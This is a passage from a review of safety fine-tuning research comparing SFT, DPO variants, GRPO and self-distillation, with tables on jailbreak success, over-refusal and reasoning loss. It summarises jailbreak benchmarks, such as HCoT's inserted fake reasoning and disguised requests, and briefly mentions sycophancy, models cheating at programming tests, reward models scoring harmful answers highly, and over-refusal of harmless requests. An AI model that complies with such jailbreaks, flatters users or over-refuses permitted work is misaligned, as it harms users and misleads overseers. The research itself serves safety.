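| Vicuna 7B | 67.5 | 78.9 | 85.6 |

These gains came with little change in maths scores. However, the experiments used only XSTest's unsafe prompts and did not test for over-refusal, which a stronger push away from harmful answers could easily increase. They also had no SFT-only baseline, so while B-DPO looks like a better way to run DPO, it may not beat SFT on the same safe answers.

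### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, try to limit over-refusal by keeping both answers near the reference model. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log \cosh\frac{\Delta(y)}{2}$$

The first part is a preference term that depends on the answers' current probabilities instead of their change since training began, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly has little effect from the start. The number $\tau$ makes a pair's effect fade sooner. The second part is zero when an answer has its original probability and grows as that probability rises or falls.

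With the paper's settings, $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, Suan would reverse the drift in the worked example. The rejected answer is already far behind, so the preference term has a weight of only about 0.0001. Suan's second part pulls both answers back up, the chosen one with a weight of 0.04 and the rejected one with a weight of 0.05. An SFT term would raise only the chosen answer and keep raising it past its original probability, whereas Suan's second part would pull it back down from there.

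Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models on Alpaca with SFT, then trained them with each preference method on a public safety dataset. These are their results in percent, averaged across the eight models. SafeDPO is a variant of DPO that requires a larger margin between two answers when one is safe and the other is not.

| Training | HarmBench attacks succeeded | XSTest safe prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
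|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 59.0 |
| Then DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 54.6 |
| Then SafeDPO | 5.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 49.9 |
| Then Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 57.7 |

DPO was safer against direct attacks than Suan, but it refused far more harmless requests and lost more knowledge. For most uses, Suan's balance looks better. Some of its advantage may come from tuning, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose its settings using XSTest and two other tests that also appear in the main comparison, while the other methods used published defaults. On Llama 3.1, though, Suan also refused fewer harmless requests and gave more helpful answers than DPO across a range of $\beta$ values.

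The SFT models were trained only on general instructions, so their 39.6% attack success rate is weak evidence of what SFT on safety data could achieve. Janiak and colleagues' comparison also did not test SFT on safety data.

### Do the repairs make the case for preference training?

These results are good evidence against using plain DPO without checking the pairs or what the trained model writes. They are much weaker evidence against SFT, because only the dual-objective experiments included SFT on the same safety data, and there SFT beat DPO on prefilling attacks and roughly matched it on GCG.

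B-DPO and Suan contain no SFT loss, so not all the repairs work by restoring SFT, and adding an SFT loss does not guarantee better safety. CPO combines a preference loss with an SFT loss, but it produced fewer safe responses on StrongREJECT than DPO in all three of Zhao, Wang and colleagues' models. The SFT loss may not be the cause, because CPO also lacks DPO's reference model. ORPO combines the same two types of loss and had a lower attack success rate than SFT, although its training used more safety prompts.

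A team that wants the benefit of preference training could reasonably start with SFT on good safety data and then add a penalty on harmful answers. To show that the penalty helped, the team would need to compare the result with a longer SFT run and with DPO.

### What changes inside the network

SFT and DPO may change a network in similar ways even when their results differ. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used a small model and an artificial language to compare supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning, which directly lowers the probability of harmful answers. Each input combined a task with something to perform it on, much as "design" can go with "bicycle" or "bomb". Some combinations counted as unsafe, and the model had to answer them with a special token representing refusal.

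All three methods made small changes that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix before safety training, $\Delta W$ the change and $a$ the layer's input, the trained layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a$$

$\Delta W a$ was close to zero for safe inputs but much larger for unsafe ones, where it pointed in directions that the original layer hardly used. The model's internal activity therefore split into two clusters, one for inputs it treated as safe and one for unsafe inputs. DPO and unlearning separated the clusters more than supervised training did, and attacks on those models were harder to construct.

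Part of the difference was the size of the weight change. Jain and colleagues scaled up the change produced by supervised training, using $W + \alpha \Delta W$ with $\alpha$ greater than 1. The model became more resistant to jailbreaks and performed as well as before on safe inputs, so SFT had apparently changed the weights in a useful direction, but not by enough.

With all three methods, successful jailbreaks produced internal activity like that of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them. The strongest attack that mixed safe and unsafe content still worked 97.2% of the time against one DPO model.

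The artificial setting probably favours DPO, because a single refusal token is easy to tell apart from a compliant answer. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, but those models had been through several kinds of training, so this finding cannot confirm the difference between SFT and DPO.

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that safety training builds on an ability to refuse that base models already have. In each of three base models, they found small groups of neurons that produce refusals, each with less than 1% of the model's parameters. Switching off the group in Llama 3 8B raised attack success on HarmBench from 48.4% to 91.2%, far more than switching off the same number of random neurons. The groups were not unique, since separate searches of one model found groups that overlapped by only 26%.

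Yu and colleagues then allowed safety training to change only the neurons in one such group. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered average attack success by 2.29 percentage points (43.81%) with SFT and 6.47 points (74.94%) with DPO. These figures imply that attack success fell from about 5.2% to 2.9% with SFT and from about 8.6% to 2.2% with DPO. Restricting DPO therefore reduced attack success more than switching to ordinary SFT would have. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, by 58.44% on average.

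## What does reinforcement learning add to supervised safety training?

Unlike SFT and most DPO, reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes during training. It can therefore reward safe answers that no demonstrator wrote and penalise the model's own mistakes. In recent comparisons, reinforcement learning usually made models harder to jailbreak, but SFT on good data often gave much of the same improvement.

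### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same request, often eight, and a program or another model gives each answer $y_i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is called the advantage. In simplified form, training increases

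$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

averaged over requests. SFT also raises $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, but always with a weight of 1 and for an answer from the dataset. GRPO gives good answers a positive weight and bad ones a negative weight. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, normally trains an extra network to predict how well an answer should score, whereas GRPO uses the group average.

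Suppose a model writes eight answers to the request for a phishing email, and two are safe. Safe answers get a reward of 1 and harmful ones 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73 for the safe answers and −0.58 for the harmful ones. Later in training, seven of the eight might be safe. The remaining harmful answer then has an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly reduces its probability.

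If all eight answers are harmful, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. This is a risk for a model that seldom refuses, like the SFT model for which Janiak and colleagues rarely found a safe answer among 16 attempts. Developers therefore often use SFT first, to make safe answers common enough to reward.

### Deliberative alignment

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to consider its safety policies in those steps.

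OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant policy text in its system prompt, and collected its reasoning and answers to safety-related requests. A reward model with access to the policy filtered these examples. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and used SFT to teach the model to reason as if the policy were still there. In the reinforcement learning stage, the same reward model scored new answers.

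The resulting o1 model resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and answered more of XSTest's safe prompts. However, these models differed in much more than their safety training.

OpenAI also ran ablations, experiments that leave out parts of a method to find out what each contributes. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, SFT gave the model a strong tendency towards safe reasoning, and reinforcement learning refined it. This qualitative result supports using both stages, but it does not separate their effects on safety from their effects on over-refusal.

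*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) reports results for a similar design in models that process images as well as text. Its SFT examples taught the model to check a draft answer against a policy. Across three types of jailbreak, the average share of safe answers rose from 43.9% to 90.2% with SFT alone and to 81.6% with reinforcement learning alone. On the type where reinforcement learning alone did worst, the rates were 90.5% with SFT alone, 59.5% with reinforcement learning alone and 97.0% with both. SFT therefore produced most of the safety gain, though the ablation measured only jailbreaks, not over-refusal.

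Even supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning together can leave a lot of unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to write policy-based training examples for six instruct models. After SFT, many of the requests that a model answered harmfully got a safe answer in more than half of its repeat attempts.

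Pathmanathan and Huang used this inconsistency to improve safety without more training. They had the model generate eight answers and kept the one for which its internal activity least resembled that of the original model processing the same text. After SFT, this cut attack success by 28% to 35%, depending on the test, while picking an answer at random hardly changed it. After GRPO, the same selection still cut attack success by 22% to 48%, so reinforcement learning had evidently not removed the original models' unsafe tendencies. The selection also lowered maths scores by 7.6% and MMLU scores by 11.4% after SFT.

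### *Beyond SFT*: is imitation insufficient?

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, argue that SFT alone cannot make reasoning models reliably safe. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview. Reasoning models can start out much less safe than ordinary ones. On the deception questions in AttaQ, a set of adversarial requests, the DeepSeek model scored 0.35 out of 1 for safety, while an ordinary Qwen 2.5 instruct model of the same size scored 0.91.

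For SFT, Jia and colleagues used STAR-1, SafeChain and R2D-R1, three public datasets of safe reasoning and answers. For reinforcement learning, they used only the prompts from STAR-1, and a general reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the reasoning and final answer together. They trained with REINFORCE++, which also avoids PPO's extra network and penalises drift from the starting model.

AIR-Bench, the second safety test, measures how often a model refuses requests that carry one of 314 types of risk. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the table's last column averages the GPQA score with scores on three sets of maths problems. Higher scores are better in every column.

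| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA (%) | Average of four reasoning tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 54.5 |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 52.7 |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 50.6 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 54.5 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
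| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 64.7 |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 59.9 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 68.1 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 68.5 |

Reinforcement learning produced the safest version of each model. A preference method trained on R2D-R1 came close on Qwen3-8B (0.79 and 0.55) but reduced the reasoning average to 64.9%.

The case against SFT depends heavily on the training dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SafeChain made it much less safe, and fine-tuning it on R2D-R1 lowered its reasoning score by almost eight points. SFT on STAR-1, by contrast, kept the reasoning average level or raised it slightly. For DeepSeek 7B, it also achieved 95% of the improvement from reinforcement learning on AttaQ and 83% on AIR-Bench. For Qwen3-8B, it achieved just over 60% on both tests.

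Granite is better evidence for Jia and colleagues' conclusion. SFT on STAR-1 raised its average AttaQ score by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for DeepSeek 7B. Granite started out safer, but DeepSeek 7B overtook it after SFT, so Granite's higher starting score cannot fully explain its small gain. Jia and colleagues suspect that the data suited DeepSeek 7B because a related model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the reasoning. The STAR-1 text was indeed more predictable for DeepSeek 7B than for Granite. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because each model trains on its own answers, and it improved Granite's safety in most categories. However, Jia and colleagues did not try SFT on answers generated by Granite or a similar model, which might also have avoided the mismatch.

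They also measured the models' uncertainty after words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. They used entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its predictions over more possible next tokens. On maths problems from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, entropy fell from 3.12 to 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1 but only to 3.00 after reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT restricts exploration and so harms reasoning. But the SFT model solved slightly more of those problems than the original (46.9% against 46.3%), which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

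The paper reports no over-refusal test. AIR-Bench would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage might come from refusing more often. The results show that SFT is sensitive to its data and that reinforcement learning did somewhat better than SFT with the best of the three datasets, but they do not establish that SFT alone is insufficient.

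### Learning to check answers before learning to give them

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) include the missing over-refusal test in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*. They also try a different kind of SFT, called SInternal, which trains a model to review its own answers without ever showing it an example of a good reply.

The model first answers each prompt eight times. Claude 4 Sonnet reviews the answers against a list of safety rules, explaining any problem and ending with a verdict of safe or unsafe. For harmful prompts, Zhang and colleagues kept one safe and one unsafe answer, and they discarded prompts that had not produced both. This left about 6,000 reviews. If $S$ is the list of rules, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the model's answer and $c$ the review, the loss is

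$$L_{\text{SInternal}} = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid S, x, y)$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, with a review as the target instead of an answer. GRPO then trains the model on the same safety prompts plus 3,000 maths problems. An answer to a harmful prompt earns a reward of 1 if it is safe. An answer to a harmless prompt must be safe and not a refusal, so the model cannot get the full reward by refusing everything.

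Zhang and colleagues tested three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the models' average results, in percent. Fortress, like WildJailbreak, contains disguised harmful requests, and HCoT inserts fake reasoning that leads the model towards complying. The last column gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

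| Training | StrongREJECT attacks succeeded | Fortress attacks succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks succeeded | HCoT attacks succeeded | XSTest safe prompts answered | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 47.6 | 49.6 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 83.3 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 1.2 | 29.2 | 22.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| SInternal's SFT | 3.1 | 20.1 | 14.0 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 83.3 |
| GRPO only | 1.1 | 16.1 | 7.6 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 75.6 |
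| SFT on STAR-1, then GRPO | 0.3 | 9.9 | 4.4 | 91.3 | 93.1 | 73.3 |
| SInternal's SFT, then GRPO | 0.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 54.7 | 97.3 | 74.4 |

GRPO alone beat SFT on STAR-1 in all four attack tests and answered more harmless prompts. This is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning than *Beyond SFT* provides. Some of the training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which may have helped on that test, but GRPO's advantage on Fortress was also large. The reward directly penalises refusals of harmless prompts, which probably explains much of the lower over-refusal.

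The kind of SFT still mattered after GRPO. Starting from SInternal gave the lowest average on every attack test, and the difference was greatest on HCoT, where the other methods barely helped.

Unlike in *Beyond SFT*, GRPO reduced reasoning performance here. Most of the fall in AIME scores came from the 8-billion-parameter model, which dropped from 83.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%, depending on its SFT stage, even though the training mix included maths problems. AIME has only 30 problems, but the model still solved at least five fewer.

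Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could tell safe answers from unsafe ones. They measured this with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 71.1 before training, 53.9 after SFT on STAR-1, 73.4 after GRPO alone and 89.3 after SInternal's SFT. A model can therefore learn to answer more safely while its ability to recognise an unsafe answer stays about the same or gets worse. The size of SInternal's lead is less certain, because Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the reviews used in SInternal's training and also labelled the test answers.

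Removing the explanations from the reviews, so that the 14-billion-parameter model learned only the verdicts, raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 6.8% to 22.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model resisted WildJailbreak attacks better when it learned from reviews of its own answers (13.6% attack success) than from reviews of another model's (19.6%).

### Trick questions as preparation

In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) add a preparatory stage that is mostly unrelated to safety. Their "cunning data" consists of 72,000 questions from a Chinese internet forum known for trick questions. A question might ask, for example, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there. Wang and colleagues reasoned that training on such questions might help a model detect harmful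 requests disguised as harmless ones.

In this stage, the model writes its own answer, and a frozen copy that has been given a hint about the trap predicts each next token in that answer. Training brings the model's predictions closer to the copy's, without a reward. This differs from both ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues then applied either SFT on 5,076 safety examples or the whole SInternal procedure, including GRPO.

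The next table averages the results for DeepSeek 7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The attack rate covers three sets of harmful requests and counts answers that the judge labelled either unsafe or controversial.

| Training | Attacks succeeded (%) | XSTest safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 4.3 |
| Cunning data | 52.8 | 2.8 |
| Safety SFT | 53.3 | 6.9 |
| Cunning data, then safety SFT | 41.4 | 8.5 |
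| SInternal with GRPO | 17.4 | 4.2 |
| Cunning data, then SInternal with GRPO | 15.1 | 3.1 |

Cunning data lowered attack success about as much as safety SFT did. Models trained on it before safety SFT were also harder to attack than models given safety SFT alone, in all nine pairings of model and test. The data's safety content could explain some of this, because 681 of the questions concerned safety and Wang and colleagues did not repeat the training without them. They also ran each setting only once.

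Cunning data helped much less once SInternal and GRPO followed. Average attack success fell by 2.35 points, but all of that drop came from DeepSeek 7B. For the two Qwen models together, attack success rose by 0.4 points. Cunning data looks more useful for a team that stops at SFT than for one that goes on to reinforcement learning.

The large gap between safety SFT and SInternal with GRPO overstates what reinforcement learning contributed. The safety SFT data contained no jailbreaks, while GRPO used prompts from WildJailbreak, and the model that supplied the safety rewards also judged the tests. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, SFT on data that included disguised requests reduced attack success on WildJailbreak's test to 1.7%.

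### How much does the first stage supply?

In Zhang and colleagues' results, SInternal's SFT accounts for 93% of the total drop in successful attacks on StrongREJECT, 67% on Fortress and only 18% on HCoT. SFT therefore produced nearly all of the reduction for direct harmful requests, while GRPO mattered more for difficult jailbreaks. But these shares depend on the order of training. GRPO alone achieved 76% of the total drop on Fortress, so the effects of the two stages overlap a lot, and either can produce most of the gain there.

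Some of the best evidence that SFT can be enough for a leading model comes from Gemini. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT, using Gemini's own data mixture, to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models were very similar to the released ones in how often they answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests that resembled them. They were also similar on tests of misaligned decisions and of cheating at programming tasks.

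The team had not expected this and cautions against assuming that it holds for other model families. The finding covers only the later training that Gemini received, so a stage with more safety data or a different reward might have changed more. SFT is also still hard to do this well, since few teams could assemble a data mixture of that quality.

### What the extra stage costs

Reinforcement learning requires far more generated text than SFT. In each of Wang and colleagues' GRPO runs, the model went through 9,100 prompts three times and wrote eight answers to each prompt every time, or about 218,000 answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The earlier SFT stage used fewer than 5,000 reviews, although the model had to write about 31,000 answers to provide material for them.

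Reinforcement learning also requires developers to decide what to reward. Wang and colleagues used separate rules for harmful prompts, harmless prompts and maths, subtracted points for very long answers, and gave −1 to any answer without markers around its reasoning. Like Zhang and colleagues, they scored only the final answer to a safety prompt, so harmful reasoning followed by a refusal could still earn full marks. Jia and colleagues scored the reasoning too, after finding that DeepSeek 7B's full responses were less safe than its final answers alone.

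Reward models sometimes give harmful answers high scores, and training then reinforces those answers. If the same model is used to evaluate the finished system, it is likely to miss the same harmful answers. Wang and colleagues used one model in both roles, as did Pathmanathan and Huang, so both groups' systems may look safer after GRPO than they are. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3Guard for the reward and Llama Guard 3 for the safety tests, which makes their gains more convincing.

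## Why can safety fine-tuning weaken reasoning, and do the model's own answers help?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs far less generated text than reinforcement learning, but it can make a reasoning model worse at maths and science. One cause researchers have proposed is that another model usually writes the example answers. Another is that SFT gives every token in those answers equal weight, although the first few often determine whether the model refuses. Both would be reasons to train a model on its own answers.

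### How large is the safety tax?

For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before safety training to after it.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a Qwen instruct model. They fine-tuned all its parameters for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests. One version of the training data, DirectRefusal, paired every request with a short stock thought and a flat refusal. The other used answers with long reasoning from SafeChain, one of the datasets that *Beyond SFT* tested.

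| Model | Harmful requests answered (%) | Average of three reasoning tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B instruct model | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8 | 56.3 |

Safety fine-tuning lowered reasoning scores by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. The loss can therefore be severe, but this experiment probably overstates its usual size, because the training data contained only harmful requests and no examples to maintain the model's maths ability.

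Training a DeepSeek model of the same size on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only 1.0 point. Huang and colleagues suspected the drop was small because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers. But the safety gain was also small, with the share of harmful requests the model answered falling from 50.7% to 42.1%.

### Imitating another model's reasoning

SafeChain and STAR-1 both contain reasoning and answers from a larger model. SafeChain has about 40,000 examples, covering harmful and harmless prompts. STAR-1 has only 1,000, which a judge model selected from a larger pool of examples whose reasoning is based on safety policies.

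STAR-1 usually makes models safer than SafeChain does, but it can also make them refuse too often. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a DeepSeek 7B model on STAR-1. Its average rate of safe answers to four sets of harmful requests rose from 45.2% to 92.0%, but its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1.4% to 29.2%. Its average reasoning score barely changed, but the same data lowered Qwen3-1.7B's from 62.8% to 57.3%.

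According to the mismatch explanation, a model learning to imitate unfamiliar wording and reasoning steps has to make them more likely, which changes parameters that other tasks also use. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average SFT loss per token. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 7.35 on STAR-1 and 1.55 on safety answers the model had written itself. These values correspond to average losses of 1.99 and 0.44, so SFT on STAR-1 has much more to change.

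In a more direct test, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek 1.5B each trained on data written by the other. Reasoning got worse in both, and Qwen's average fell by 22.6 points to about 42%. Copying DeepSeek, which started out as the weaker reasoner, cannot fully explain Qwen's drop, because Qwen ended well below DeepSeek's own 54%.

### When a teacher's refusals make students less safe

Safety fine-tuning can weaken safety as well as reasoning. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned three instruct models on these answers with LoRA, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts, some in languages missing from the training data.

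About a third of o1-mini's answers were "boundary" cases that engaged carefully with a risky request, for instance by steering through an unsafe role-play. The team repeated the training with only the simple refusals. Each cell shows the percentage before training, after training on all the answers, and after training on simple refusals alone.

| Model | Jailbreaks succeeded | School maths problems solved |
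|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5 → 13.9 → 5.9 | 70.4 → 62.6 → 61.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 5.0 → 21.6 → 12.0 | 60.6 → 53.0 → 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 → 4.0 | 92.1 → 87.5 → 87.7 |

Llama's small rise to 13.9% was not statistically significant, but the other two models clearly became less safe. The simple refusals also came from o1-mini, yet they made Llama and Qwen safer than before. So an unfamiliar author alone cannot explain the loss of safety, and the content of the answers seems to have mattered more. The maths loss fits the mismatch explanation better because it remained after the filtering, though training only on jailbreak prompts could also have caused it.

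*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, also found that distillation and other post-training may systematically weaken safety, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

### ThinkSafe: the model as its own teacher

ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, does without an outside teacher:

1. Take the harmful and harmless prompts from SafeChain, but not the answers.
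2. Before each harmful prompt, add an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Have the model answer these prompts, and the harmless ones without the instruction.
3. Discard any answer that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labels unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining answers with ordinary SFT, leaving the instruction out of the training input.

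This is a form of context distillation, which Touvron and colleagues used for Llama 2. It relies on the model already being able to reason about harm when instructed to, so it may fail on a base model without any safety training.

The mathematical argument for ThinkSafe starts from the idea that safety training should remove harmful answers and otherwise change the model as little as possible. Let $r$ be any set of target probabilities that includes only safe answers. Its distance from the original model is

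$$\text{KL}(r, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the original model's answers that are safe, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ is the original model with its unsafe answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. The first term is unavoidable. The second is zero only if the target is exactly the model's own safe answers.

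In the phishing example, the model refuses with probability 0.2, explains how to spot phishing with probability 0.3 and writes the email with probability 0.5. Removing the email raises the probability of refusing to 0.4 and of explaining to 0.6, at a KL of 0.69 from the original distribution. A teacher that always refuses would set a target with a KL of 1.61. Steering also distorts the ratio of refusals to explanations. If the instruction made the model refuse 80% of the time and explain 15% of the time, the filtered target would have a KL of 1.11, which is worse than filtering without steering but better than the teacher's target.

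The advantage of the model's own answers over a teacher's therefore depends on how much the instruction distorts them. The argument also applies only to the training target, and a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the model will stay as good at maths.

When Lee and colleagues left out the steering, Qwen3-8B became no safer. However, they kept a prompt only if all five of the model's answers to it were safe. A prompt that gets a safe answer half the time has about a 3% chance of meeting that requirement, so most of the prompts they kept were ones the model already handled well. Keeping every safe answer would have been a fairer test.

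These are the main results for Qwen3-0.6B, in percent. The last column averages three sets of maths problems and GPQA.

| Training | HarmBench requests answered harmfully | StrongREJECT requests answered harmfully | XSTest safe prompts refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.44 | 66.45 | 5.20 | 44.95 |
| DirectRefusal | 43.85 | 11.82 | 83.60 | 40.62 |
| SafeChain | 58.64 | 72.84 | 0.00 | 39.86 |
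| STAR-1 | 56.64 | 38.02 | 22.40 | 41.69 |
| ThinkSafe | 40.37 | 33.87 | 6.40 | 43.97 |

ThinkSafe has easily the best balance here, although the model still answers 40% of HarmBench's requests harmfully. Training on bare refusals made the model refuse 83.60% of safe prompts. On DeepSeek 8B, STAR-1 led to fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe, but also to weaker reasoning and more over-refusal. Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the harmfulness tests, which may make ThinkSafe look safer than it is.

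Lee and colleagues found much smaller reasoning losses than Huang and colleagues did. DirectRefusal lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by 4.3 points and did not lower Qwen3-8B's. Lee and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices, whereas Huang and colleagues changed every parameter, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Fresh and stale answers

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared training a model on its own fresh answers with training it on stale answers from older models. They paired each plain prompt with a version that added a jailbreak or a user's mistaken opinion. They then used SFT to teach the model to respond to the altered version with the fresh or stale answer to the plain prompt.

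Fresh answers gave better results than stale answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo on both general knowledge and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with the user's mistake. This was true in every model, apart from one tie on sycophancy.

The jailbreak results were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts after training on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after training on its own. However, training on an older model's answers consistently led to lower MMLU scores than training on the model's own. The older answers seem to harm knowledge more consistently than safety, and the harm may be small when the two models are close in ability.

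The same experiments compared SFT with DPO. For each jailbreak, DPO's chosen answer was the model's reply to the plain request, and the rejected answer was its reply to the jailbreak. DPO often blocked at least as many jailbreaks as SFT on fresh answers, but it refused more harmless requests.

SFT on fresh answers cut jailbreak success against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but it also left the model answering only 75.5% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues had left such prompts out of the training data and expect that adding them would help.

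### The first few tokens

ThinkSafe's answers come from the model itself, but they stay fixed during training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that using fixed answers is a second source of the tax. They had Qwen3-0.6B answer 500 harmful requests and compared its next-token predictions with those of a copy given a safety instruction. The predictions differed most in the first 10 tokens, and the gap shrank after about 30. The gap was also large for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and for some formatting marks.

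The SFT loss weights all tokens equally. In a 500-token example, the first 10 tokens account for 2% of the loss terms, and the rest can alter how the model reasons while adding little safety. The examples also contain only good openings, so they don't train the model to recover if it still begins with "Sure".

The argument is plausible but somewhat oversimplified. Tokens with equal weight can still have unequal effects, because training on tokens the model already predicts confidently hardly changes it, and ThinkSafe's data consists largely of such tokens. SFT can also include bad openings, as Zhao, Cai and colleagues showed by training models to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

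### OPSA: correcting the model as it writes

Fu and colleagues call their alternative OPSA. As in the training on cunning data, the model writes its own answer to a request $x$ and learns from a frozen copy's next-token predictions. Here the copy, called the teacher, gets an extra instruction $c$ instead of a hint about a trap. For harmful requests $c$ calls for a refusal, and for harmless ones it calls for help. In simplified form, the loss for one answer is

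$$L_{\text{OPSA}} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the model would start with "Sure" with probability 0.7 and "Sorry" with probability 0.3, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this token is 0.79. The loss is zero wherever the model and the teacher make the same prediction. Training therefore concentrates on the points where the instruction matters, and nobody has to mark them.

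The teacher's quality depends on the instruction it is given, so Fu and colleagues tried 30 instructions and chose the one that most often turned the original model's harmful answers into safe ones.

They then compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, using the same prompts and training all parameters. Each cell shows the percentage before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. The first column averages three tests, and the last covers maths, science and programming.

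| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
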